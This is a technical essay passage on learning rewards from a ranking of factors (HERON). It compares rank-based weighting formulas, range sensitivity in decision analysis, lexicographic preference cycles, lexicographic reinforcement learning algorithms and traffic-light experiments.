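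The margins can produce labels that contradict the ranking. Suppose one segment is better than another by 0.9 standard deviations on queue length and by 0.9 on waiting time, worse by 1.7 on delay, and equal on everything else. Adding these differences in order of rank gives running totals of 0.9, 1.8 and 0.1. These are all positive, so any weights that put queue length first, waiting time second and delay third give this segment the higher reward. HERON's rule treats the two differences of 0.9 as ties and labels the other segment as better because of delay.

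### Turning a ranking into weights

Decision analysts have long had to get numbers from people who could give only an order. One of their solutions, rank-order centroid weights, takes the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For three factors, this is the same as averaging $(1,0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, which gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. For $n$ factors, the weight of the factor in place $i$ is

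$$w_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac{1}{j}.$$

The sum-reciprocal weight for place $i$ is $1/i+(n+1-i)/n$, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. With geometric weights, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one above it. The table shows the weights these formulas give six factors.

| Place in ranking | Centroid | Sum-reciprocal | Geometric, ratio 0.716 | Geometric, ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
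| 1 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

No formula for turning a ranking into weights can recover what the person left out. Centroid weights give segment G a total of 0.73 and segment H 0.72, so they favor G, which is the wrong choice for Ben. Sum-reciprocal weights for three factors are 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17. They give G 0.67 and H 0.74, so they favor H, which is the wrong choice for Ana.

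Such formulas still do well on average. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, tested three of them and found all three surprisingly good at identifying the best option, with centroid weights the most accurate. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM* (multi-criteria decision making), used a type of simulation that Barron and Barrett had introduced. Each trial draws "true" weights at random and keeps only their order, which a formula turns back into weights. The trial then draws random scores for several options and checks whether the same option comes out best under both sets of weights.

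With six factors and six options, centroid weights gave the right winner in 84.8% of trials when the true weights were random shares of a fixed total, compared with 17% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 80.1% when the program drew each true weight separately between 0 and 100 and then rescaled them. The first method favours centroid weights because they are the average of the shares it draws. Sum-reciprocal weights were right in 83.1% of trials with the first method and 85.1% with the second, so their accuracy depended less on how the true weights were drawn.

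These figures are based on the assumptions that the person ranks the factors correctly and that a weighted sum is the right form for the reward. They also come from choices between only a few options. With three factors, the centroid hit rate fell from 90.2% with three options to 79.1% with fifteen, and an agent in training effectively chooses among far more behaviours. A miss matters less, though, when the chosen option is almost as good as the best one.

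*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tests eight formulas against a large sample of weights that people had given in actual decision analyses, rather than random weights. Sum-reciprocal weights came closest on average, and geometric weights with a ratio of 0.716 did as well on three of the four measures. Centroid weights did relatively poorly. The table above helps explain these results, since the two successful formulas give almost identical weights and centroid weights put more on the top factor.

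A ratio of 0.716 also means the priorities are fairly flat. The top factor has a third of the total weight, and the next two together outweigh it. The top factor can outweigh all the others combined only if the ratio is about 0.5 or less. A comparison tree lets a clear win on the top factor override any number of losses on lower factors. This rule is stricter than most people would want, if the people in this sample are typical.

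Weights computed from a ranking are a natural baseline for HERON because they need the same human input but no comparisons or reward model. If HERON can't beat them, learning from the ranking has added nothing over computing the weights directly. Bukharin and colleagues made this kind of comparison using geometric weights, choosing the ratio from ten values between 0.1 and 1.0. A fixed ratio of 0.716 would make the comparison stricter in one respect, since neither method would need a tuned weight.

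### A little more than an order

People often know more than the order of the factors. Danielson and Ekenberg let the simulated person also state whether each factor is "slightly more important", "more important" or "much more important" than the next. These answers count as one, two and three steps down a scale, and the formula uses each factor's position on the scale instead of its rank.

Suppose Ana says that queues are much more important than waiting, and waiting slightly more important than emergency stops. The factors then have positions 1, 4 and 5, and the extended sum-reciprocal formula gives them weights of 0.66, 0.21 and 0.13. These weights rank G above H, as she does. If Ben answers "slightly" both times, his weights stay at 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17, which rank H above G, so the two answers are enough to distinguish him from Ana.

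Across all the simulations, the words raised the average hit rate of the sum-reciprocal formula from 82.8% to 86.9%. The simulated people used the words consistently, which real people might not. In a related procedure by Jean Simos, people order cards with the factors' names and insert blank cards wherever the gap in importance is larger. Its average hit rate was 86.2%. Danielson and Ekenberg report that decision-makers have received it well, although small changes in the order of the cards can change the weights unexpectedly.

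HERON could use such answers to set the margins. A narrow margin would suit a factor that is much more important than the next, because even a small difference in that factor should decide the comparison. A wide margin would leave more comparisons to the next factor.

### Do people start with the top factor?

Bukharin and colleagues argue that a comparison tree resembles the way people decide. Some psychological research supports this. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, review research by Payne and colleagues and conclude that people often choose by simple rules, including lexicographic ones, that avoid trading one objective against another.

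The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a well-known rule of this kind, take-the-best, in 1996. It applies to factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger. The person checks one clue at a time, starting with the clue that most often points to the right answer, and decides as soon as a clue favours one of the cities. The clues are therefore ordered by accuracy, and anyone can look up the right answer. A ranking of traffic factors expresses what someone wants, so there is no such answer to check it against. Even perfect accuracy on questions about city sizes wouldn't show that the same kind of rule produces good labels for traffic lights.

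The way people choose also doesn't always match what they want from a choice. Someone may compare flats by rent alone because weighing everything is tiring, and later regret the long commute. A computer doesn't tire, so it need not stop at the first clear difference. Morton and Fasolo recommend studying these shortcuts partly because this shows what formal analysis can add to unaided judgement.

People's priorities can also depend on their current situation. Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people chose between two jobs. One had limited social contact and a 20-minute commute, and the other had moderate social contact and a 60-minute commute. When the researchers told people that their current job was isolated but only ten minutes from home, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute. When the current job was very sociable but 80 minutes away, only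 33% did.

A fixed ranking of commute and social contact, with fixed margins, would give the same answer in both cases. People evidently gave more weight to whatever they stood to lose. A traffic engineer whose junction has short queues and long waits might likewise rank queues first, and one whose junction has long queues and short waits might rank waiting first, even if both would be happy with the same finished junction.

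### Is ranking easier, and is it better?

The claim that people find it easier to rank factors than to give them numbers is plausible, and Danielson and Ekenberg also make it. Morton and Fasolo report early results from a related comparison of scoring options in words and in numbers. More numerate people found numbers easier, while people who were less numerate but more fluent with words found words more manageable. A designer who thinks in numbers might therefore not gain much from a method that avoids them.

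A ranking may be easier to give than numbers, but even inexact numbers can contain useful information that a ranking discards. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (Jia, Fischer and Dyer, 1998) simulated people whose judgements were right on average but contained random errors. At some levels of error, weights based on ratio judgements led to better decisions than weights based on rankings.

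In conjoint analysis, a market research method, people judge whole product descriptions and an algorithm infers how much each feature matters to them, much as a reward model does from trajectory comparisons. Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, developed a method in which people instead answer questions about the importance of the features themselves, and the questions adapt to their answers. In tests on digital cameras with 12 features and laptops with 14, it predicted people's choices substantially better than adaptive conjoint analysis, and also better than the traditional way of asking about features directly.

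This is encouraging for HERON because it shows that people can describe their priorities factor by factor, at least for products they might buy. But the direct questions worked best in an adaptive procedure that estimated how important each feature was, so the result doesn't show that a ranking alone would have been enough. Few people also know traffic control as well as they know cameras.

### Importance without a range

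The question of whether queues are more important than waiting is incomplete unless it says how much of each. Most people would accept one more car in the queue to save an hour of waiting, but few would accept twenty more cars to save a second. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much of one objective must be gained to make up for achieving less of another. A ranking contains no amounts, so people have to imagine them, and different people may imagine different amounts.

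In the traffic experiments, for example, Bukharin and colleagues write that queue length significantly outweighs waiting time and the other factors, yet the tuned formula they take from Zhang and colleagues gives queue length, waiting time and delay the same weight of $-0.5$. Both can be right, because a factor's effect on the reward depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. Suppose queues at a junction with four lanes vary between 0 and 20 cars. Delay can't exceed 1 per lane, so it varies between 0 and 4 at most. Going from the worst reading to the best then adds 10 points for queues and at most 2 for delay. At a quieter junction where queues never exceeded two cars, the same formula would make delay the more important factor.

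*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives an example of what can go wrong. A buyer who considers price far more important than the other three factors gives it a weight of 0.7 and each of the others a weight of 0.1.

| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance (0–10) | Style (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
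| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

Analysts commonly rescale each factor so that the best available option scores 10 and the worst scores 0. The Cavalier then gets 10 for price and the Accord gets 0, although the Accord costs only $200 more. With the buyer's weights, the Cavalier wins with 7.0 points, ahead of the Saturn with 4.1 and the Accord with 3.0. (Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord, apparently a slip.) The buyer saves about 1% of the price but gets a car that is worse in almost every way.

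The correct remedy is to scale each weight in proportion to the factor's range. Monat calculates that the weight for price should fall from 0.7 to 0.18, below the other three weights. Price is the buyer's top priority when choosing among cars in general but the lowest when choosing among these three cars, so the correct ranking changes along with the weights.

HERON's default would lead to the same mistake the buyer made. The standard deviation of the three prices is at most $100, so a $200 difference exceeds the margin. With price ranked first, the Cavalier beats the Accord on price alone, regardless of performance or style. Dividing each factor by its standard deviation before weighting it, as designers of weighted sums often do, has the same effect. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* shows that when options are ranked by a weighted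 average, the final ranking depends on the scoring scales even if the weights stay the same.

### What people do when the range changes

People could avoid this problem if they adjusted their judgements to the range they are shown. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights less than they should. Monat reports adjustments from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment.

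How people are asked about importance strongly affects how much their weights respond to a factor's range, the distance between its worst and best levels. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods. When people rated importance directly, their weights largely ignored the range, with a range-sensitivity index of 0.12 in Monat's summary. The index was 0.62 for swing weighting, which asks how much it is worth to move a factor across its full range, and 0.63 to 0.78 for questions about explicit trade-offs. The trade-off questions also put more weight on the most important factor than the other two methods did, so how dominant the top factor appears depends partly on the question.

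Even an index of 0.62 isn't enough for the car buyer. With the partly corrected weights that Monat lists, the Cavalier still beats the Accord, 5.07 points to 4.94.

An earlier study, *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978), found that people barely adjusted their weights to the range. It concluded that people already have a plausible range in mind, so they don't change their weights when the available options change. Monat also cites six experiments by Beattie and Baron. Range affected the weights in only one, which used artificial scales that the participants couldn't relate to anything they knew.

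This can be rational. An engineer who ranks queues first may be thinking of all the queues they have seen, and the ranking is sensible for that range. The error comes from applying it to data with a different range. Monat keeps people's weights and changes the scales, so that each factor runs from the worst to the best value the person would consider. For a buyer who expects televisions to cost between $4,000 and $6,000, prices of $5,050 and $5,200 score 4.75 and 4.0 out of 10, instead of 10 and 0.

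HERON could use the same idea by setting each margin in the factor's own units. The car buyer might choose a margin of $500, so that all three prices tie and the other factors determine the choice. For the traffic lights, the designer could describe a junction where every factor is at its worst level, with stated numbers, and ask the engineer which factor they would most want to move to its best level, and which they would move next. The answers would form a ranking that applies to known ranges of the factors.

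The ranges also change during training. Once the agent has learned to keep queues within two cars of the minimum, the engineer may care more about shortening the waits than improving the queues further, but HERON keeps using the original ranking.

### When importance depends on the situation

A factor's importance can change from one moment to the next. The main example in *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) is a robot arm in a kitchen. Its distance from the stove matters a great deal when the stove is hot and not at all when it is cold. *Context Matters* argues that the person's underlying preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, so the robot shouldn't have to learn a new reward for each.

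The method learns a calibrated version of each factor, which takes the original reading and the whole state and returns an adjusted reading between 0 and 1. For example, when a stove is cold, every distance from it should give the same adjusted reading. A reward model then combines the calibrated factors as a weighted sum.

To learn the calibration, the robot asks about one factor at a time. It shows a person two situations and asks which one respects that factor better, or whether there is no difference. For distance from a laptop, the person might choose an empty mug held nearby over a full one. If the stove is off in both situations, the right answer for distance from the stove is "no difference", however close the arm is. The algorithm fits the calibration to these answers with the Bradley-Terry formula.

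Questions like these require less of a person than a ranking does, because the person never has to compare one factor with another. The trade-offs between factors still come from ordinary comparisons.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared their method, which uses calibrated factors, with several other methods in simulation. Each method received the same number of questions in advance and then learned new rewards from comparisons. With 5 to 10 comparisons, their method ranked pairs of situations up to 15% more accurately than the best alternative. The advantage was smaller when the importance of all three factors depended on context. The method also sometimes failed to learn that a factor was irrelevant in certain situations, such as when the stove was off, because randomly chosen questions seldom covered them.

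The researchers then asked 12 people to teach two factors, with 100 questions for each: how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect the distance from the stove. Participants rated the calibrated factors as closer to their preferences than the original ones, even after 25 questions. The ratings improved with 50 questions and then levelled off. Participants judged displays of what the model had learned, so the study doesn't show how a robot trained on it would behave.

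The participants also disagreed with one another. For distance from the person, six had broadly the same preference, and the other six had five different ones. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five had their own preferences. Similarly, one engineer's ranking may not represent the preferences of a city's drivers.

Calibrated factors would solve only part of the problem for HERON. Suppose distance from the stove comes first in the ranking. When the stove is cold, all calibrated distances are equal, so the next factor decides, as it should. But a comparison tree can't let a low-ranked factor override a clear difference in a higher-ranked one. If emergency stops come fourth and the road is icy, a calibrated factor could count each stop as ten, but a clear difference in queues, which rank higher, would still decide the pair. In a weighted sum, the larger stop count could outweigh the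 difference in queues.

### A study that would settle it

Most of this evidence comes from decisions about cars, jobs and cameras, or from simulated people. To find out whether a ranking is enough to train an agent, the same people would have to rank the factors, set weights and compare trajectories for the same task. In a precedent from decision analysis, *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people used four weighting methods to evaluate possible US nuclear waste sites, and the researchers checked how consistent each method was and how well the methods agreed.

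Researchers could run a version for traffic lights by recruiting engineers and drivers and showing them recordings of a junction. The researchers would time each person on all three tasks, given in random order. Participants would rank the factors twice, once without any ranges and once after seeing the worst and best level of each, and repeat both rankings a week later. If the two rankings differ, a ranking made without ranges is unreliable. If they agree even when the researchers make one factor's range very small, people are probably ignoring the ranges.

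The researchers would then build four rewards for each person: one from the weights, one from the comparisons, one from the ranking through HERON's rule, and one from the ranking through a fixed formula such as sum-reciprocal weights. Testing these only on further pairs of clips would favour the reward learned from comparisons, because the test would resemble its training. It would be fairer to train an agent on each reward and have the person judge long recordings of all four agents without knowing which is which. If the two agents trained on the ranking did equally well, there would be little reason to build the comparison tree. If both did clearly worse than the agent trained on the person's own weights, the likely cause would be that the ranking lacks exchange rates between the factors.

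## Whether a learned reward keeps the order it was given

HERON turns a person's ranking into labels and then fits a reward to those labels. Either step can alter the priorities that reach the agent, even when the person fully stands by the ranking.

### Labels that form a cycle

Take three new segments with two factors, where higher totals are better. The margin is 10 for the first factor and 1 for the second.

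| Segment | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

A and B differ by 8 on the first factor, which is within the margin, so A beats B on the second factor. B beats C in the same way. But C leads A by 16 on the first factor, which exceeds the margin, so C beats A. These three labels form a cycle, so no reward function can fit all of them.

If the data contain each of these pairs once, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three segments get the same reward, for an average loss of 0.69 per pair. If the model put A one point above B and B one point above C, the loss would be 0.31 on each of the two pairs it got right and 2.13 on the third, for an average of 0.92. The best fit therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer any of the three segments.

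If the pair A and C appears twice as often as the others, the best fit puts C about 0.84 above A and B halfway between them. That reward contradicts two of the three labels. Because the current policy determines which segments occur, the same ranking can produce different rewards at different stages of training.

Bukharin and colleagues don't mention cycles, so applying this to HERON is an inference from their rule. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied the rule in 1969 under the name "lexicographic semiorder". A semiorder is a ranking that ignores differences below some threshold. He showed people gambles that ranged in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked almost equal, but chose the better chance when comparing the two ends of the range. Tversky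 had selected participants who showed this tendency in an earlier test, so the experiment shows that people can choose in cycles but doesn't measure how many do.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise explains cycles in human preferences as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) instead traces cycles to groups, since three people with different but consistent preferences can produce a cyclic majority. It assumes that a single person never has cyclic preferences. HERON's margins can create cycles from one person's ranking, even if that person would never choose in a cycle.

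*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce a set of preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that one segment beats another divided by the chance that it loses. In the Bradley-Terry model, they equal the difference between the two segments' rewards, and these differences cancel around a loop. If A is more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, all three log-odds are positive, so no Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce these preferences exactly.

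Some models allow cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits a set of comparisons into a consistent ranking and a cyclic remainder, and warns that a model without the cyclic part distorts the ranking. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses the General Preference Model, which scores pairs of answers and can therefore represent cycles. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't train directly on these pairwise scores, because at each step it needs a score for its own behaviour alone.

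### How the fit softens the ranking

Few groups of three segments form a cycle. If six factors are independent, each is evenly spread over its range, and every margin is one standard deviation, about 3% do, compared with 25% if labels were chosen by coin toss. With two factors instead of six, the figure is about 0.2%. Still, a thousand segments contain 166 million groups of three, so 3% is about 5 million cycles, and they push the fitted reward in a consistent direction.

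Suppose two independent factors are each evenly spread between 0 and 1. The first has a margin of 0.29, one standard deviation, and the second has none. Segment J scores 0.65 and 0.1, and segment L scores 0.35 and 0.9. J ranks above L because its lead of 0.30 on the first factor is just above the margin.

Against a random opponent, J wins on the first factor 36% of the time and ties on it 58% of the time. It wins a tenth of those ties, so it wins about 42% of its comparisons overall. L wins on the first factor 6% of the time but wins nine tenths of its ties, so it wins about 58% overall. If the data contain every pair once and each segment has its own adjustable reward, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks segments by their number of wins. L therefore gets the higher reward, although the rule ranks J above L. A segment K with 0.5 on both factors completes the cycle, since J beats L, L beats K, and K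 beats J.

When the first factor is between 0.29 and 0.71, raising it by 0.1 adds 10 percentage points to a segment's win rate, and raising the second factor by 0.1 adds about 5.8. The fit ranks these segments exactly as a weighted sum with weights of 1 and 0.58 would. With a margin of 0.1, the second weight would be 0.2. Setting the margin therefore has much the same effect as setting a weight, though the person who ranked the factors never specified a weight.

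A neural network trained on uneven data will follow this pattern only roughly. The softening may be welcome, because the weights people chose in real decision analyses were much flatter than a strict priority order. But if someone ranks collisions first because no gain on other factors could make up for one, such gains may still outweigh a collision in the learned reward.

### Strict order without margins

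Setting every margin to zero removes the cycles, because in a strictly lexicographic order, if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. But the top factor then decides nearly every pair, so the labels contain almost no information about the other factors, except where they are correlated with the top one.

Even with unlimited labels, no reward function could represent the full order, because Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical function can represent a lexicographic order over all pairs of real numbers. For each value $x$ of the first factor, the function would have to give $(x,1)$ a higher number than $(x,0)$, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of $x$ can't overlap, because a pair with a higher $x$ always ranks higher. Each gap must contain a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number, which is impossible because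 there are more real numbers than fractions.

Computers store only finitely many values, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them, but it does point to a practical difficulty. If each of two factors has 10,000 possible values, one step on the first must change the reward by more than 9,999 steps on the second. An error of 0.1% of the reward's full range would then be larger than the entire effect of the second factor.

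### Five ratings and five weights

With only a few possible values per factor, an ordinary weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking exactly. HelpSteer's answers have five ratings from 0 to 4. Take the weights

$$625,\quad 125,\quad 25,\quad 5,\quad 1$$

in order of importance. A one-point lead on the top rating adds 625 to the total. The largest possible deficit on the other four is $4\times(125+25+5+1)=624$, so the answer with the lead always wins. The same holds at every lower level. This is how ordinary numbers work, except that the digits run from 0 to 4: the 3,125 possible sets of ratings get 3,125 different totals, from 0 to 3,124.

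If every margin is below one point, HERON's rule and this weighted sum agree on every pair of answers. Geometric weights with a ratio of 0.2 have the same proportions as the weights in this sum, so a designer could apply the strict order without training a reward model. The rule and the sum can disagree if a rating's standard deviation, and therefore its default margin, is above 1. For example, with margins of 1.1 on two ratings, the rule prefers an answer rated (0, 4) to one rated (1, 2), (1, 2) to (2, 0), and (2, 0) to (0, 4), a cycle that no weighted sum can reproduce.

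However, the weights have to be far enough apart. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items, each scored 0 or 1. Its reward, which the paper calls lexicographic, counts only the primary items if an idea meets at least four of them, and all nine items otherwise. An idea that meets three primary and four secondary items therefore gets 7 points, while one that meets all five primary items gets 5. Giving each primary item 5 points and each secondary item 1 would keep the intended order, because the four secondary items together would be worth less than one primary item.

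### One answer or the average of many

A reward can rank single answers correctly and still rank policies differently from the lexicographic order. Suppose correctness comes first and helpfulness second, with weights of 625 and 1. The first policy always scores 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness, for a total of 1,254. The second always scores 0 for helpfulness, but has a one in a thousand chance of scoring 3 for correctness instead of 2, so its average total is about 1,250.6. The weighted sum ranks the first policy higher, while the lexicographic order ranks the second higher because its average correctness is greater.

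A lexicographic order over average results ranks the second policy higher, because its average correctness is 2.001 instead of 2. Larger weights wouldn't solve the problem, since for any finite weights a small enough chance would reverse the order again. HERON's rule compares single answers and would select the steady policy's answer 999 times out of 1,000. Most people would probably also favor the steady policy here, which suggests that they don't always mean a strict order over averages when they give a ranking.

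Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rewards that are a single number and depend only on the current state and action. They prove that such a reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several factors only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. HERON's reward model is of this type, however large its network.

The reason is that a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy is expected to reach it, with later visits discounted. Each factor's expected total has the same form. If the overall value depends only on these totals, it must therefore be a weighted sum of them. No such sum can represent a lexicographic order, except in special cases where only one factor matters. Skalse and Abate show that other natural goals, such as ranking policies by their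 worst factor, cannot be represented this way either.

This theorem concerns the order of all policies, including bad ones. Getting only the best policy right is much easier. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives a point for each of its actions and nothing for any other. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, large enough weights also make the lexicographically best policy optimal, but the size needed depends on gaps between policies that the designer doesn't know in advance. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training on a complex problem seldom finds the best policy, so the reward needs to rank imperfect ones correctly.

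They also prove that if two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only in scale and zero point. For a single factor, a complete ranking of trajectories would therefore determine which gambles are worth taking. But real data include only trajectories that can happen in the environment, and their order may not determine the sizes of the gaps between their returns.

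An alternative is to replace the single number with a list of utilities that are compared lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends expected utility theory to such lists. It identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent a set of preferences, and shows that the best policy can still choose its action from the current state alone.

### Keeping the order inside the learning algorithm

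Lexicographic reinforcement learning applies the ranking while the agent learns, without combining the factors into one reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) generalises the 1998 algorithm by Gábor and colleagues and proves that the generalised version converges.

The agent keeps a separate Q-function for each factor, which predicts the factor's future total after each possible action. To choose an action, it discards every action whose prediction for the top factor is below the best one by more than a small tolerance. It repeats this with each following factor on the remaining actions, and picks at random if several are left at the end. When it updates the Q-function for a lower factor, it assumes that its future actions will respect the higher factors.

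Suppose A, B and C in the first table are forecasts for three actions, with the margins as tolerances. C has the best forecast on the first factor, 16. B is within 10 of it, but A isn't, so the agent discards A. B beats C on the second factor, so the agent chooses B. There is no cycle because the agent compares every action with the best one, rather than with each of the others in turn. But the choice depends on which actions are available. If C were unavailable, A would be within 10 of B on the first factor, and the agent would choose A.

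*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses the same kind of filter to plan routes when the effects of each action are known. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the agent first minimises expected violations of social norms and considers its ordinary reward last.

The convergence proof by Skalse and colleagues requires a tolerance above zero but below the smallest difference between any two actions' true forecasts, which usually can't be known before training. For larger tolerances, they have a weaker guarantee that, on each of the top two factors, the final policy's return is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the lexicographically best policy, where $\tau$ is the tolerance. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 10 points. The guarantee doesn't cover lower-ranked factors.

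Their other family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It improves the top factor first, then improves the next one more slowly while penalising any loss on the first, and so on. Each update amounts to a weighted sum of the updates for the individual factors. The algorithm changes these weights during training, raising a factor's weight when performance on that factor falls too far.

In tests on randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, training time grew more slowly than the number of factors. Skalse and colleagues also compared their algorithms with three methods for learning under safety constraints, running each ten times on three tasks. On a version of CartPole with a safe zone for the cart, all the lexicographic agents learned fairly safe behaviour, and one also earned about as much reward as agents trained without a safety constraint. On a grid with dangerous squares,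 that algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward. Two other lexicographic algorithms earned the most reward there and were about as safe as most of the competing methods.

The third task was a busy road junction, with avoiding collisions ranked first and reaching the destination second. Every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, which is debatable because the algorithms improved only on the second-ranked factor.

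Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier approaches in this field as heuristics that lack theoretical guarantees and whose agents sometimes fail to reach the goal. They propose an algorithm that adjusts the policy by projection, which removes the part of an update that would harm a more important factor.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, develop this idea further and try to avoid tuning thresholds. They calculate a gradient for each factor, which is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves that factor fastest. They then look for the direction closest to the gradient of the least important factor that doesn't reduce any of the more important ones. In symbols, an update $d$ must satisfy

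$$g_i\cdot d\ge 0$$

for the gradient $g_i$ of every factor. Suppose the policy has two parameters, the top factor's gradient is $(1,0)$ and the second factor's is $(-1,1)$. Following the second gradient would harm the top factor, so the algorithm removes the first component and uses $(0,1)$.

For each update, the algorithm picks a random level of the ranking and ignores the factors below it, because if it always started from the least important factor, it could stop improving the others. If no useful direction exists at that level, it moves up one.

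Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simple map where an agent must stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals. Swapping the priority of the two goals changed which one the agent favoured. In results averaged over ten runs, only the full method completed the tasks in the right order in all three settings after a million steps. With one goal, the rival methods scored higher on reaching it but failed to avoid the obstacle. Without the random choice of level, the agent scored higher on the less important of two goals, because it had explored too little and its gradient estimates were misleading. The projection can't reliably protect a factor when the algorithm estimates that factor's gradient poorly.

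The extra computation is small for a short ranking. Finding the direction took about 0.9 milliseconds with one goal, compared with 18 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver, though the advantage disappeared at 100 goals. The experiments used only one type of environment, and the method assumes that priorities never change.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies similar ideas to training a language model to imitate several specialist models. For each answer, the method picks the specialist for the most important objective on which the answer falls short, and alters that specialist's corrections wherever they conflict with a higher-priority specialist.

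*Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) studies repeated single choices and gives an upper bound on how much reward an algorithm loses while it learns. For the $i$-th factor in the ranking, the bound is proportional to $1+w+\dots+w^{i-1}$, where $w$ measures how strongly higher priorities affect lower ones. With $w=2$, the bound for the sixth factor is 63 times the bound for the first. The guarantee weakens quickly further down the ranking, though the actual losses may be much smaller than the bound.

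For the junction, a lexicographic agent would need to learn six forecasts, and the designer would have to set tolerances or use a method like that of Qiu and colleagues. Training would not produce a single reward function that people could inspect or give to another agent. HERON produces one that works with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, but it may make the ranking less strict. Bukharin and colleagues did not compare HERON with lexicographic reinforcement learning, so their experiments don't show which follows a ranking more closely.

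## Which approach trains better agents

Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with hand-set weights in experiments on traffic lights, computer programs, written answers and simulated robots. HERON did as well or better in nearly all of them. Its lead ranged from clear to negligible, and in several experiments the methods differed in more than their use of the ranking.

### Four junctions

The traffic experiments used a simulated two-by-two grid of junctions with one agent at each. The roads between junctions were 400 metres long, and 700 cars an hour entered on each incoming lane. Each agent acted once a second. Training lasted three episodes of 3,000 steps, a total of two and a half hours of simulated traffic.

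The agents learned with QCOMBO, an algorithm that Zhang and colleagues designed for networks of traffic lights. A light that gives a busy road a long green can congest the next junction, so agents trained only to improve traffic at their own junction do badly as a group. In QCOMBO, each agent learns from its own reward while a separate neural network learns to predict the reward of the whole grid, and training penalises disagreement between the agents' predictions and that network's.

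HERON's main ranking put queue length first, waiting time second and the other four factors below. Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with agents trained on a weighted sum of the normalised factors, with geometric weights that followed the same ranking. They also trained a separate policy on each factor and combined the policies' outputs to choose each action. A third set of agents trained on Zhang and colleagues' tuned formula, which was also the reference reward for scoring all the methods.

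HERON's agents scored higher than all the others, with $p<0.005$ in a t-test. Bukharin and colleagues show the scores as learning curves and do not state how many training runs the test covers. The combined policies did badly here and on every other task in the 2023 version that included them. That isn't surprising, since a policy trained only to avoid light changes gets the most reward by never changing the lights.

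### Beating the formula on its own score

Agents trained with HERON surprisingly scored higher than agents trained on the scoring formula itself. The latter can't have found the policy that maximises the formula in 9,000 steps, because no other policy could have outscored it. Discounting can also cause a difference in scores, because agents give later rewards less weight during training. The formula was the goal in this experiment, so HERON's reward can't have described the goal better and must have been easier to learn from.

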